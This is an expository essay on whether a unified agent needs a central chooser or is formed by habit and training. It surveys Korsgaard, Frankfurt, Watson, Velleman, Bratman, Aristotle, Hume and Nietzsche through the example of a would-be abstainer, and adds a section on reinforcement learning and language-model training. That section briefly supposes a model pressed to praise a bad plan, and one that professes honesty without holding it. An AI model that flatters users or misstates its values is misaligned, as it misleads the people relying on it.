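# How competing drives become one agent: habit and training versus a central chooser

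## What it means for many motives to act as one self

People have many motives, which often pull in different directions, yet a person mostly behaves as a single agent. The same is true of animals and, in a looser way, of machines that learn from reward. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to explain this unity. Here, a drive means a standing motive, such as hunger, ambition or a trained tendency to help, that pushes behaviour toward some kind of outcome. An old explanation is that the agent contains a central chooser, separate from the drives, that decides which one the agent acts on. The psychiatrist George Ainslie gives Plato's reason and Augustine's temperance as examples in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2003). The opposing explanation is that habit, reward and training fit the drives together without a chooser.

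A woman named Joan wants to stop drinking, and on Friday morning she resolves to drink nothing at a party that evening. At the party, a friend offers her a glass of wine. Joan craves it, but she still wants to be sober. She also wants to please the friend, who opened the bottle for her. She drinks the wine. Anyone would say that Joan drank it, but one could also describe the evening as a contest among her motives, in which the craving, together with the wish to please, outweighed the wish to be sober. What makes the drinking her own act, and not just the result of that contest?

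On the standard theory in the philosophy of action, Joan's own mental states caused the movement in the right way. She wanted wine and believed that the glass held wine, and together the desire and the belief moved her arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, David Velleman objected in 1992 that a person can disown any such desire, so desires and beliefs do not "add up to the agent's being involved". Alfred Mele replied that Joan is still involved, because it is people who deliberate and decide, not their desires. On his view, a person who acts on a desire she disowns takes part in the act defectively. Mele seems right that Joan drank, but his reply doesn't describe the defect, and describing it requires distinguishing several things that are called unity.

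### Unity of action, consistency over time, endorsement

*Unity of action* means that the agent does one thing at a time instead of stalling or doing two incompatible things. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard illustrates it with people whose corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain, has been surgically cut. If the halves disagreed about what to do and each simply sent its own orders to the limbs, the two sides of the body would try to do different things, and neither half would get anything done. Korsgaard concludes that a person is one agent at any given moment because "you must act, and you have only one body with which to act". Unity of action does not require much. Joan has it whether she drinks or puts the glass down, and a dog has it when it leaves its bowl to bark at the postman.

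*Consistency over time* means that the agent's choices at different moments and in different settings fit together. Joan's evening drink does not fit her morning resolution. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) discusses a similar drinker, who resolves in the morning to have one glass at a party. She knows that her view will change at the party, then change back afterwards and bring regret. This conflict can arise without any change in her general outlook. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) gives an earlier version of the case, set at dinner, in which the drinker still prefers a life of one-glass dinners to a life of two-glass dinners, even while she prefers a second glass this once. Consistency also allows an agent to change her mind. Bratman's law student, who moves from criminal law to tort law for good reasons, keeps the larger plan of earning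 a degree, and sticking with criminal law would be mere stubbornness.

*Endorsement* means that the agent stands behind the motive it acts on and does not experience it as alien. Harry Frankfurt's *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005) gives the fullest account. People can step back from their own thoughts and desires and approve or disapprove of them. For Frankfurt, therefore, merely having a desire gives a person no reason to satisfy it. She must first settle whether to identify with it or push it away. If she identifies with it, it gets some place, perhaps a low one, among her priorities. If she pushes it away, it gets none, and if it overpowers her anyway, its hold on her is tyrannical. Frankfurt's 1971 paper had already made the point with an unwilling addict, who can sensibly describe his craving as "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Endorsement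 does not require enthusiasm. Frankfurt counts weary resignation as acceptance, and he thinks acceptance is the default, so ordinary that people rarely notice it.

These can occur separately, as small changes to Joan's evening show. If she drinks in one smooth movement while detesting the craving and remembering her resolution, she has only unity of action. If she instead decides, gladly and without inner protest, that tonight does not count, she endorses what she does, but her decision conflicts with the one she made that morning. Bratman finds the same pattern in a young man whom Jean-Paul Sartre described, torn between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. If he chooses to stay, then reconsiders and chooses to fight, each choice expresses a value that he holds and does not think outweighed. He therefore governs himself at each moment but not across the two choices.

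A person can also be consistent without endorsing what keeps her so. Joan might take a drug that makes alcohol sickening and stay sober for a year, wanting wine at every party and resenting the drug each time. Bratman's example is Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast before the sirens sing. While they sing, he follows his plan only because the ropes hold him, and Bratman calls this self-management as opposed to self-governance. Finally, Joan's commitments may be in good order and she may still fail to act. She may have cared for years about both sobriety and her friend, and approve of both concerns, yet stand with her hand half out until the friend gives up.

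It is less clear whether endorsement and consistency are ultimately independent. Frankfurt holds that caring about something involves wanting to go on wanting it, which ties what a person endorses to the future. Bratman goes further and argues that a policy can count as the agent's own view because it organises her thought and action over time. On that account, Joan's resolution counts as her own view more than her passing preference for the wine does. This may be true, but it is a theory of where endorsement comes from, and it would explain nothing if "endorsement" and "consistency" meant the same thing.

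### Three jobs for the will

Ainslie points out that the everyday word "will" covers at least three processes. The first is *starting a movement*, as when Joan lifts her hand, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought could be explained without a concept of will. The second is *keeping to a long-range plan*, which is what people mean by willpower. The third is *owning a plan*, or fitting it into the whole self so that it feels like one's own. Ainslie suggests that familiar failures of ownership led the psychologist Daniel Wegner to call the will an illusion.

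The habit and central-chooser accounts disagree about how people keep to their plans and what makes those plans their own. They do not disagree about starting a movement, which a drinker does whether he lapses or abstains. Keeping to a plan makes a person consistent over time, while owning it means endorsing it. A good account of willpower may therefore leave ownership unexplained, because Joan could refuse every drink for a month and still feel that somebody else had made the rule.

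Victorian descriptions of willpower tend to imply a central chooser. Ainslie quotes James Sully, who wrote in 1884 of "a new force distinct from the impulses primarily engaged", which joins the weaker side and tips the balance. This fits how resisting a drink feels, but an established habit or a well-rehearsed rule might feel the same, so the feeling does not settle whether a separate force exists.

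### Conditioning, habit and character

Conditioning is a change in behaviour that comes from experiencing which cues and acts lead to reward or punishment. It has two forms, which Noba's teaching module *Conditioning and Learning* treats as the most fundamental kinds of learning. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, the textbook case, salivated at a signal that had regularly come before food. In instrumental conditioning, an animal learns what follows from its own behaviour. For example, a rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more.

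Both forms apply to Joan. Over the years she has heard the sound of a cork just before drinking alcohol, so the sound alone can make her crave it. *The role of impulsivity and perceived availability on cue-elicited craving for alcohol* (2012) measured this kind of effect in social drinkers. Their craving rose above its starting level after exposure to alcohol cues and fell below it after exposure to water. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about problem drinking craved alcohol more overall, but there was no sign that the cues affected them more than the others. Drinking has also brought Joan rewards, such as relief from tension and the company of pleased friends, which have made her more likely to drink.

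Such learning is hard to undo. Rats that have learned to press a lever for alcohol give up pressing when the alcohol stops, which psychologists call extinction. According to the review *Translational opportunities in animal and human models to study alcohol use disorder* (2021), cues that once accompanied alcohol reliably bring the pressing back, although the lever still delivers none. The effect does not fade when experimenters repeatedly present the cues without reward, and it can grow with time. So Joan brings to the party both her resolution and a learned response that may outlast many sober evenings.

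A *habit* is a learned disposition to act in a certain way when a familiar situation recurs. If Joan pours a drink whenever she gets home from work, she may do it without any craving, prompted only by the time and the kitchen. Habits can also serve her plan. Someone who has asked for sparkling water at fifty parties hardly deliberates at the next one.

Aristotle used *habituation* to mean the forming of character by repeated practice. (In the laboratory, the word means the fading of a response when its stimulus repeats.) A person becomes temperate by doing temperate things, at first perhaps with effort and under someone's guidance, until she takes pleasure in moderation and sees the point of it. Aristotle also thought that people are partly responsible for their characters, because their own voluntary acts helped to produce them. Frankfurt disagrees. He thinks what matters is whether a person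 now takes responsibility for a disposition by identifying with it, however she came to have it. If he is right, a complete history of Joan's training would still leave open whether she endorses the result. A follower of Aristotle can answer that people also learn to stand behind their motives by practice.

### How machines learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely. It resembles instrumental conditioning, though nothing in the method requires the machine to feel the reward. The learner has a *policy*, a learned rule that goes from what it observes to what it does. In a given situation the policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the learner draws one action from these probabilities. The environment, or a scoring program, returns a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters,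 the numbers inside it, and the cycle starts again. In one simple version the adjustment is

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, R for the reward, b for a baseline such as the average reward so far, and α for a small number that sets the size of the step. The last part of the formula is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely in situation s. A reward above the baseline moves the parameters in that direction, and a reward below it moves them the opposite way.

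Suppose engineers train a delivery robot by rewarding it for each parcel it delivers and for keeping its battery charged. The robot has to learn one policy that serves both goals. The training rule only makes well-rewarded actions more frequent, and it includes no central chooser that compares deliveries with battery charge. However, a large neural network might develop something like a central chooser during training, so the simplicity of the rule does not prove that the trained robot lacks one.

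A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Training usually starts with an algorithm that runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the network to make each actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token, about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Because the text comes from many authors, the network learns to continue either side of an argument.

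Developers next train the network to imitate examples of the conduct they want, mostly conversations in which an assistant answers well, using much the same prediction rule. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes answers and each one gets a score. The score may come from human raters, a second network trained to predict the raters' judgements, or an automatic check such as running the model's code. Training raises the probability of answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers often mix or repeat these stages.

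The scores commonly reward several things that can conflict, such as being helpful, being truthful and refusing dangerous requests. A user who hopes to hear praise for a bad business plan puts a model in a position similar to Joan's with her friend. Unity of action is easy for a language model because it produces one token at a time, although a later sentence can still undo an earlier one. Researchers can test consistency over time by comparing answers across many conversations. Endorsement is much harder to establish, because a model can learn to write "I value honesty" without endorsing honesty.

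### The rival positions

On the *governing standpoint* view, Joan is one agent because she decides among her drives from a point of view that she takes to be herself. On the *formation by habit* view, practice and reward have already put her drives in order by the time the glass appears, and this order is her character. On the *bargaining* view, which Ainslie defends, the preferences that dominate Joan at different times limit one another much as traders in a market do, and the ego is a product of this bargaining. On *mixed* views, learned or adopted plans and policies govern Joan's choices, rather than a separate self.

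These camps overlap. Korsgaard defends a governing standpoint but denies that it requires a separately existing entity in the mind. This matters because a literal inner chooser with motives of its own would seem to need another chooser inside it. Bratman, whose view is mixed, also wants self-governance without "a little person in the head". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche*, Friedrich Nietzsche took the self to be a shifting organisation of competing drives. This is close to Ainslie's bargaining view, except that Nietzsche's drives struggle for mastery instead of reaching agreements.

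## Philosophical arguments that a unified agent needs a governing standpoint

Christine Korsgaard's argument for a governing standpoint starts from the difference between what a person does and what happens to her. If Joan blushes at a party and takes a glass of wine, only taking the glass is something she does. Both movements have causes inside her, so an inner cause isn't enough to make a movement her own. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (1999) holds that a movement is an action only if it comes from the person as a whole, and not from some force working in her. Because a collection of impulses is not yet a whole, something must unify them, and on Korsgaard's account a person does this by deliberating and choosing under a principle.

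### Combat and constitution

Korsgaard opposes what she calls the Combat Model, on which reason and passion are separate forces that fight for control of the person. The abstract of the 2008 reprint credits this model to David Hume, but the article itself, also published in Spanish as *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (2022), more fairly presents him as describing a common opinion. He answered that opinion by denying that reason is a force, which leaves passion with nothing to fight. Korsgaard thinks he should first have asked whether the model made sense. If Joan drinks because her craving beat her reason, the drinking seems no more her own doing than a muscle spasm. One could add Joan as the person who chooses between the two, but if she is neither her reason nor her passion, it is unclear what she is or how she could choose. If she prefers reason on its merits, she must already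 be reasoning, and then it is hard to see how she could ever prefer passion. This argument against a separate inner chooser is as good as any from Korsgaard's opponents.

Her alternative, the Constitutional Model, comes from Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city. Plato's city has rulers who make the laws, auxiliaries who enforce them and defend the city, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants who supply its needs. He finds matching parts in the soul. A thirsty man may refuse a drink because he judges that it would harm him. Plato reasons that a single part could not both pull him toward the drink and hold him back, so appetite and reason must be distinct. Anger and indignation belong to a third part, spirit, as when Leontius wants to look at some corpses, is disgusted with himself, and scolds his eyes.

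Korsgaard reads the parts of the soul as stages of a decision. Appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out what reason decided. These are metaphors, but they have the advantage of also fitting cases without conflict. If the drink is harmless and the thirsty man drinks it, he has still assented to his thirst rather than merely been moved by it.

A city's constitution lays down comparable stages, and following them makes an act the city's own. A Spartan who attacks an Athenian puts Sparta at war with Athens only if he is a soldier acting on the rulers' orders. The procedure's authority does not depend on good results. The winner of an election takes office even if a better candidate lost, and an acquittal stands even if new evidence shows that the defendant was guilty. Korsgaard argues that people accept such outcomes because they could not act together without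 some procedure. She thinks a single person is in the same position. Joan needs some way of settling what to do, and what she settles in that way is her decision.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard denies that her theory makes reason the central chooser. A person identifies with her whole constitution, she says, and follows reason only because the constitution gives reason the task of ruling. She draws this point from Immanuel Kant's theory of the state. For Kant, a sovereign who governs directly is a despot, even when the sovereign is a majority of the people. In a republic, officials act as delegates under a constitution, so nobody has to hold sovereignty. If the analogy holds, Joan is one agent because all of her follows the same procedure. One passage of the book does suggest a separate self. When a person deliberates, Korsgaard writes, it is "as if there is something over and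 above all of your incentives" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2017, *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*). But "as if" describes how deliberation seems to the person deliberating, and the constitutional theory does not require a separate self to exist.

### Why the procedure needs a principle

Kant's account of choice supplies the content of the procedure. Suppose Joan expects to enjoy the wine. If pleasure were a law for her, she would drink it straight away. But Kant holds that a free will has no law except one that it gives itself, so Joan has to ask whether she could will, as a law, the policy of drinking for this sort of pleasure. Kant calls such a policy a maxim, and the requirement that one be able to will it as a law is the categorical imperative. Korsgaard's version of this requirement is modest at first. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*,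 explains that people need only act on what they take to be reasons, and so treat relevantly similar cases alike. Deriving morality from this requirement takes further argument.

Korsgaard argues that an agent must have some such principle by imagining a person without one, whose every choice applies only to the present case. This person has nothing to identify with except the impulse she is acting on, and a moment later she has only the next impulse. She is "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses", and there is nobody to be the author of what she does. When Joan wants both the wine and her sobriety and applies a principle that favours sobriety, she has to regard the principle as expressing herself. If she regarded it as one more force that happened to favour sobriety, she would again be only an observer of the conflict.

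Garnett doubts this and offers a strong counterexample, taken from Harry Frankfurt. A mother has concluded that the best reasons favour giving up her child for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she finds that she cannot, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She has not changed her mind about the reasons. She need not want other mothers to do the same, or want to do it again herself with another child. Yet it would be strange to say that nobody acted. Korsgaard seems to have shown that an agent must identify with something more than whichever impulse she happens to have, but the mother does this without a general principle.

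According to Pendlebury (2025), other critics object that picturing a person as stepping back from her desires makes them look like brute, alien impulses, unfit to be even provisional reasons. Several of these critics suspect that Korsgaard does not intend this implication. The objection matters here because desires that already reflect what a person cares about might need much less organising than brute impulses, which need something outside them to organise them.

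### Frankfurt's addicts and Watson's objection

Frankfurt looks for the governing standpoint among the desires themselves. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he calls desires to do something first-order desires. Animals have these too, but people can also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, without wanting to act on it. Joan wants her desire for sobriety to be the one that moves her to act, and Frankfurt calls this stronger kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. An agent without any second-order volitions is a "wanton". A wanton may be clever at getting what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him to act. All animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are.

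Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants that desire to prevail, so he is defeated each time he takes the drug. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he can neither win nor lose because he has no stake in which one prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt says that this addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but that he takes the drug freely, because he wants the craving to move him. All three addicts act alike but differ in whether they endorse the desire that moves them. Frankfurt explains this difference by how one desire relates to another, without bringing in a chooser.

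A second-order volition is still a desire, and Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why it should count as the person's own position. Adding it to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Joan might want to be moved by her wish for sobriety but be indifferent to whether *that* want prevails, which would make her a wanton one level up. Frankfurt (1971) had foreseen an endless regress of higher-order desires and answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no question about them remains. Watson calls this answer arbitrary because it rules out going higher without explaining what is special about the desire at which the person stopped.

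Watson prefers to distinguish desiring from valuing, and traces the distinction to Plato. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see no good at all in doing so, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. A person's standpoint is made up of her values, which are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good life. She normally asks which course of action is most worth taking, not which of her desires she would like to be moved by, so she need not consider higher-order desires.

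Training has a subordinate role in this theory. Watson describes someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it although she sees no justification for staying married. She may express the aversion in moral language and feel guilty when she acts against it, but for Watson it is no more one of her values than hunger is. He seems right about the aversion, but the standards by which she now judges her marriage may also have come from her upbringing. Watson distinguishes what she judges good from what merely moves her, and training could have shaped both.

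Frankfurt answered Watson in a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, which Urrutia (2010) summarises in *The Despotic Fragment*. In his example, someone adds up a column of figures and then checks the result. The check might be wrong, and so might a check on the check. Stopping out of boredom would be arbitrary, but he may instead stop because he is confident of the answer and expects any further check to agree. Likewise, a person is wholehearted, and can stop examining her desires without being arbitrary, when she finds no conflict in her attitudes and expects none from more reflection.

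This shows that stopping need not be arbitrary. It may not explain the desire's authority, however, because the comparison with arithmetic is imperfect. A sum has a correct answer, and agreement among the checks is evidence of it. If Joan finds no conflict in herself, this might be either because she has thought hard about drinking or because years of sober parties have eliminated the rival desire. Frankfurt can reply that the origin of the harmony makes no difference, but he would then have to accept that practice can produce endorsement just as well as reflection can.

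### Velleman's motive and Bratman's plans

David Velleman thinks a theory of agency must identify something in the mind that plays the agent's role. In his view, an agent reviews her motives and adds her support to the one with the better reasons. Whatever plays this role cannot be a motive she could step back from, because she would then be reviewing it, and the role belongs to whatever does the reviewing. Velleman proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If Joan wonders whether to go along with this desire, she is looking for reasons for and against it, and so is already acting on it. When she puts down the glass because she has better reason to, the desire to act on reasons reinforces her wish to be sober, and the reinforcement counts as Joan's own contribution. This resembles the "new force" that James Sully described in 1884, except that Velleman's force is itself a desire.

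Velleman's *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996) connects the proposal to an old dispute about whether a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it appeals to an inclination they already have. He thinks reasons do depend on an inclination, but one that a creature must have to be an agent. Velleman has also criticized Plato and Frankfurt for treating inner conflict as the basic problem of agency, since animals suffer from it too. A dog torn between its food bowl and the postman has conflicting motives but doesn't need a reason to prefer either.

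Velleman's theory depends on a psychological claim that argument alone can't establish: that people have a general desire to act for reasons, and that it is strong enough to make a difference. *Agency and Alienation* argues that we should recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits rather than look for an agent among the workings of the mind. This is close to Mele's reply that people, not their desires, deliberate and decide. The point is fair, but it doesn't help us tell the willing addict from the unwilling one.

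Michael Bratman also asks which attitudes represent a person's own point of view, but he looks at the role they play over weeks and years. In a 1999 essay that Urrutia also describes, Bratman held that a person identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as a reason in her deliberation, provided this does not conflict with her other standing decisions about what to treat as a reason. Suppose Joan has decided to treat her wish to please her friend as a reason, but not her craving for wine. When she considers how long to stay at the party, she counts her friend's pleasure, but not the wine, as a reason to stay, even on an evening when she gives in to the craving.

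Bratman's later work gives this task to policies. His theory of planning describes how plans connect what an agent does at different times, as Joan's resolution does. Because she decided on Friday morning not to drink, she can arrange to drive home. She also has to work out what to tell her friend, which she would not have thought about without the resolution. If she is reasonable, she does not reconsider her decision each time a tray goes past. If Bratman is right about where a policy gets its authority, the resolution also accounts for some of her endorsement. This explanation does not require a chooser above the policy, because Joan makes the resolution by ordinary deliberation and it then shapes her later deliberation.

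### The regress objection

If a chooser inside Joan settles the conflicts among her drives, it must have motives of its own, or it would have no basis for preferring one drive to another. But those motives could also conflict, and it would then need another chooser inside it to settle them. This regress refutes any theory that posits a literal inner person. It also refutes Frankfurt's 1971 theory if a desire gets its authority merely from its place in the hierarchy, since desires can conflict at every level. Frankfurt himself wrote that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires may stop a person from acting at all, or leave her a bystander to what she does.

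Garnett points out that a reflective agent can also step back from her principle of choice and see it as one more force at work in her. She would then need a principle for choosing her principles. Korsgaard replies that the regress ends if some principles are constitutive of rational activity, meaning that anyone who engages in the activity is already trying to follow them. Garnett concedes that Korsgaard may be right, but observes that the argument about the heap of impulses was supposed to prove that principles are constitutive of action, so Korsgaard can't assume it as a premise. Her version of the argument therefore escapes the regress only if she has some other proof that principles are constitutive.

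Velleman's version is stronger because he needs only the claim that to question a motive is to ask for reasons, which is plausible whether or not action always requires a principle. An agent who questions the desire to act for reasons is already moved by that desire, and so cannot judge it from a standpoint independent of it.

Watson, Bratman and the later Frankfurt avoid the regress by doing without a final judge. On Watson's view, Joan can criticise any of her values, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps; if she gave them all up at once, she would have no standpoint left. Bratman's policies have authority as long as they fit together, and Frankfurt's wholehearted person has no remaining conflict for a higher judge to settle. These theories do not imply that every conflict can be resolved. Watson expects some people to have tensions they cannot resolve, and Chappell (2010), in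 a review of *Self-Constitution*, suggests that being conflicted is sometimes rational. In everyday life the regress rarely starts. As Garnett says, most people avoid Hamlet's fate by breaking off reflection when the situation becomes pressing and acting from whatever they have not yet stepped back from.

The drawback of all these escapes is that the reviewing stops at something the agent did not choose, or at least did not choose independently of values the agent already had. Joan never decided to care about reasons, and she had values before she could assess any. Urrutia, who sets out Frankfurt's and Bratman's theories in order to attack them, objects that the theories give reflection an unearned authority over everything else that moves a person.

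In a later paper on the virtues, Korsgaard argues that Aristotle cannot explain moral responsibility, because his virtues do not meet the requirement that an agent make herself into the agent she is. But an agent who makes herself must also begin somehow, and Chappell asks how anyone could act on principle for the first time. Chappell answers that the capacity grows gradually, like the ability to read, so there need not be a first occasion. This sensible answer also means that some process other than choice under a principle brings a child to the point where she can choose under one, and training is the obvious candidate.

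### The problem of bad action

Korsgaard ties unity to goodness, which makes it hard for her to explain how bad people act, a difficulty the other theories avoid. In the *Republic*, Socrates argues that a band of thieves who cheated one another would get nothing done, and that injustice has the same effect inside a soul. A completely unjust person would be at war with himself and unable to act. Yet unjust people seem to get a great deal done. Kant has the same problem. If only action under the categorical imperative is free, then a cruel act is just an effect of the wrongdoer's desire, and it is hard to see why anyone should blame him for it.

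Korsgaard replies with the example of a house. A house is a shelter that people can live in, so one with a leaking roof is bad *as a house*. Its builder was still building a house, but he did it badly. Similarly, a bad action falls short of a standard that anyone who acts is trying to meet. Her example is Harriet, a free adult modeled on a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Whenever Harriet has an important decision to make, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. Nobody forces her, so she governs herself, but she does it by letting Emma govern her.

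Plato's account of bad constitutions adds several ways of being poorly unified. A lover of honour stays unified until the right course is to surrender. A miser forcibly suppresses his expensive desires, and may lose control when the temptation is great enough. The "democratic" person acts on each desire in turn. Korsgaard's example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, goes out for some air, decides to look for a book in a shop, but on the way meets a friend who takes him to a bar. The noise gives him a headache, and he goes home without having a beer, unable to study. The tyrant subordinates everything to one obsession.

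Garnett argues that this reply confuses two kinds of unity. In the argument about the heap, unity has no degrees, since a person either has some principle of choice or is a mere series of impulses. Jeremy has a principle, which is to do whatever he most wants at the time, and he follows it all evening. Korsgaard must therefore mean that some principles unify a person better than others, and she needs a separate argument that this second kind of unity belongs to the nature of action. Garnett then retells the story with better motives. The book is a rare edition that Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and he is in love with Neil. His evening fails just as badly, but nothing is wrong with how he governs himself. The tyrant is a further problem for Korsgaard, because he sticks to his goal more firmly than anyone else in Plato's list.

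Pauer-Studer similarly argues that wrongdoers often plan with great care and may be thoroughly unified. She adds that Korsgaard's account of bad action undermines Korsgaard's own case for morality. If an autonomous will is by definition one under the categorical imperative, nobody can autonomously adopt a wrong law. But if people can autonomously adopt one, autonomy alone does not commit them to morality. Pauer-Studer proposes treating the categorical imperative as constitutive of the practice of morality, not of agency itself. A chess player who makes one illegal move is still playing chess, while one who rejects the rules has stopped playing but has not stopped acting.

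Chappell offers some historical support for Korsgaard. Chappell says that effective villains are common in fiction, but that Hitler got up late and ranted at his generals, and Himmler spent much of his time designing uniforms and medals. A few anecdotes are weak evidence, and Chappell allows in a footnote that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. Laziness and incompetence are also different from disunity, since a man can pursue one evil aim his whole life and be bad at it.

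So the case for linking unity to goodness looks much weaker than the case that an agent needs some settled way of deciding, which an obsession or a rule of always obeying Emma can provide. Korsgaard's best case for something more concerns consistency over time. She discusses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who intends to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. Because he expects to grow conservative with age, he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to release him. Korsgaard says he is at war with himself, since he treats his future reasons as obstacles instead of asking whether they are good ones. If his wife can hold to the plan, why can't he? The criticism is fair to a man who could keep his resolution and doesn't try. But Garnett notes that even a very virtuous person might have good evidence that her character will decay,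 and might then have a duty to bind herself in advance.

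## Philosophical arguments that habit and training form the self

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that the training that prepares people to act on principle consists of practice. People learn moral virtue by doing, as they learn to play the lyre or to build houses. They have sight before they use it, but nature gives them only the capacity to learn virtue, and they become just only "by doing just acts". A stone thrown upward ten thousand times will never get into the habit of rising, whereas a child can grow up brave or cowardly depending on how she gets used to acting in danger. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, so Aristotle thinks learners need teachers.

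This training changes what people enjoy. For Aristotle, the best sign of someone's character is how she feels about what she does. A person who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if she is glad to abstain, but not if she resents it. Abstaining also makes people temperate, which makes it easier to abstain. At her first sober party, Joan might count the minutes until she can leave. A year later, her craving might have weakened enough that nothing has to overrule it. She might like driving home with a clear head, which would make the next party easier.

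Aristotle later contrasts the temperate person with the merely self-controlled one, whom translators call "continent". Neither acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure. But the self-controlled person, he says, has bad desires and would enjoy giving in to them, while the temperate person has no such desires. The Combat Model that Korsgaard attacked describes the self-controlled person fairly well. Aristotle treats her as second best because her desires still conflict with her reason. It is uncertain how many people can become temperate. If learned responses to alcohol cues are as durable in people as in rats, Joan may have to settle for self-control.

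### The place of choice in Aristotle's account

The idea that people become just by doing just acts raises a puzzle, because anyone who does such acts would seem to be just already. Aristotle answers that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone told her what to write, without being a grammarian. Likewise, a child who shares her toys because her father told her to does a just act, but not yet as a just person would. To act as a just person does, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character.

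For Aristotle, choice is part of the virtue that practice produces. He defines choice as deliberate desire for things in one's own power, and says that children and animals lack it, although both act voluntarily. In his account, people stop asking what to do once they have traced the matter back to "the ruling part" of themselves, which does the choosing. He compares this part to Homer's kings, who announced their choices to the people.

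On Aristotle's account, people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. Which ends seem good to a person depends on her character, which depends on what she has practised. Scholars dispute how far Aristotle also lets reason correct a person's ends. On either reading, the ruling part sounds like a central chooser but cannot have first put the drives in order, because it starts from ends that training has already shaped.

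### Hume's bundle and Nietzsche's drives

David Hume's account of the self has no ruling part. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he reports that when he looks into himself he always finds some particular perception, such as heat, love or pain, and never a self that has it. He concludes that a person is "a bundle or collection of different perceptions", which resemblance and causation connect so closely that we mistake the series for one lasting thing. In an appendix, he admits that he cannot satisfactorily explain what unites the perceptions. His argument is more about what a self is than how it chooses, and it supports the habit view only weakly, because a central chooser might well fail to find itself when it looked inward.

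Friedrich Nietzsche applied a similar doubt to action. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he says that people who say "lightning flashes" picture the lightning as separate from its flash. He thinks they make the same mistake when they imagine a neutral self behind a strong person's deeds, free to use its strength or hold it back. For Nietzsche, there is no such doer, only the deed. In another late book, quoted in Katsafanas's *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (2013), he calls the ego "a fable, a fiction, a play on words". He holds that there is only an arrangement of drives.

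In *Nietzsche's account of self-conscious agency*, Katsafanas takes a drive to be a disposition that affects what a person notices and how she feels about it. He explains that an aggressive drive aims at aggressive activity itself and can be directed at whatever object is available, unlike an ordinary desire such as thirst, which goes away when a person drinks. If nobody deserves a rude remark, the drive can make a distracted cashier look insulting, and the person who snaps at her thinks he is answering a snub. Nietzsche often describes drives as if they were people, each wanting to master the rest, and some scholars take this literally. Katsafanas objects that this reading explains one agent by positing many small ones, and so repeats the mistake of positing an inner chooser.

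Kantians hold that when a person reflects on a motive, she suspends its influence and can decide freely whether to act on it. *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will* (Katsafanas 2014) uses jealousy to explain why Nietzsche disagreed. A jealous man may step back and ask whether he has good reason to be jealous. But his jealousy makes a short phone call seem furtive and a late arrival seem suspicious, so he finds plenty of reasons, as Othello does.

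Katsafanas concludes that a decision is one motive among others, and that it helps determine what a person does just as one of several forces helps determine which way an object moves. He calls this the vector model. On the rival "triggering" model, desires can tempt a person but cannot produce action until the will consents. Katsafanas's example is an alcoholic who decides to resist the vodka in front of him, holds out for a while, and then drinks. His decision had some force, but less than his craving. Joan's resolution on Friday morning would likewise add some force against drinking the wine without settling whether she drinks it.

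Conscious thought can also change the drives themselves, though slowly. A religious man who believes that sex is sinful feels shame along with his desire. If he loses his faith, the shame may fade over the years, and the desire will then affect him differently. Nietzsche says that people must learn to think differently so that eventually they may "feel differently". This is close to Aristotle's training of pleasure, but it works through repeated interpretation instead of repeated action.

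Katsafanas imagines two people with identical motives who both pity someone in distress. They interpret their pity differently, and only one of them helps. This example needs more support, because if drives guide reflection, it is unclear why the two would reflect differently. Katsafanas could answer that they learned different concepts from their cultures. Their thoughts would then be real causes of what they do, but would still depend on training.

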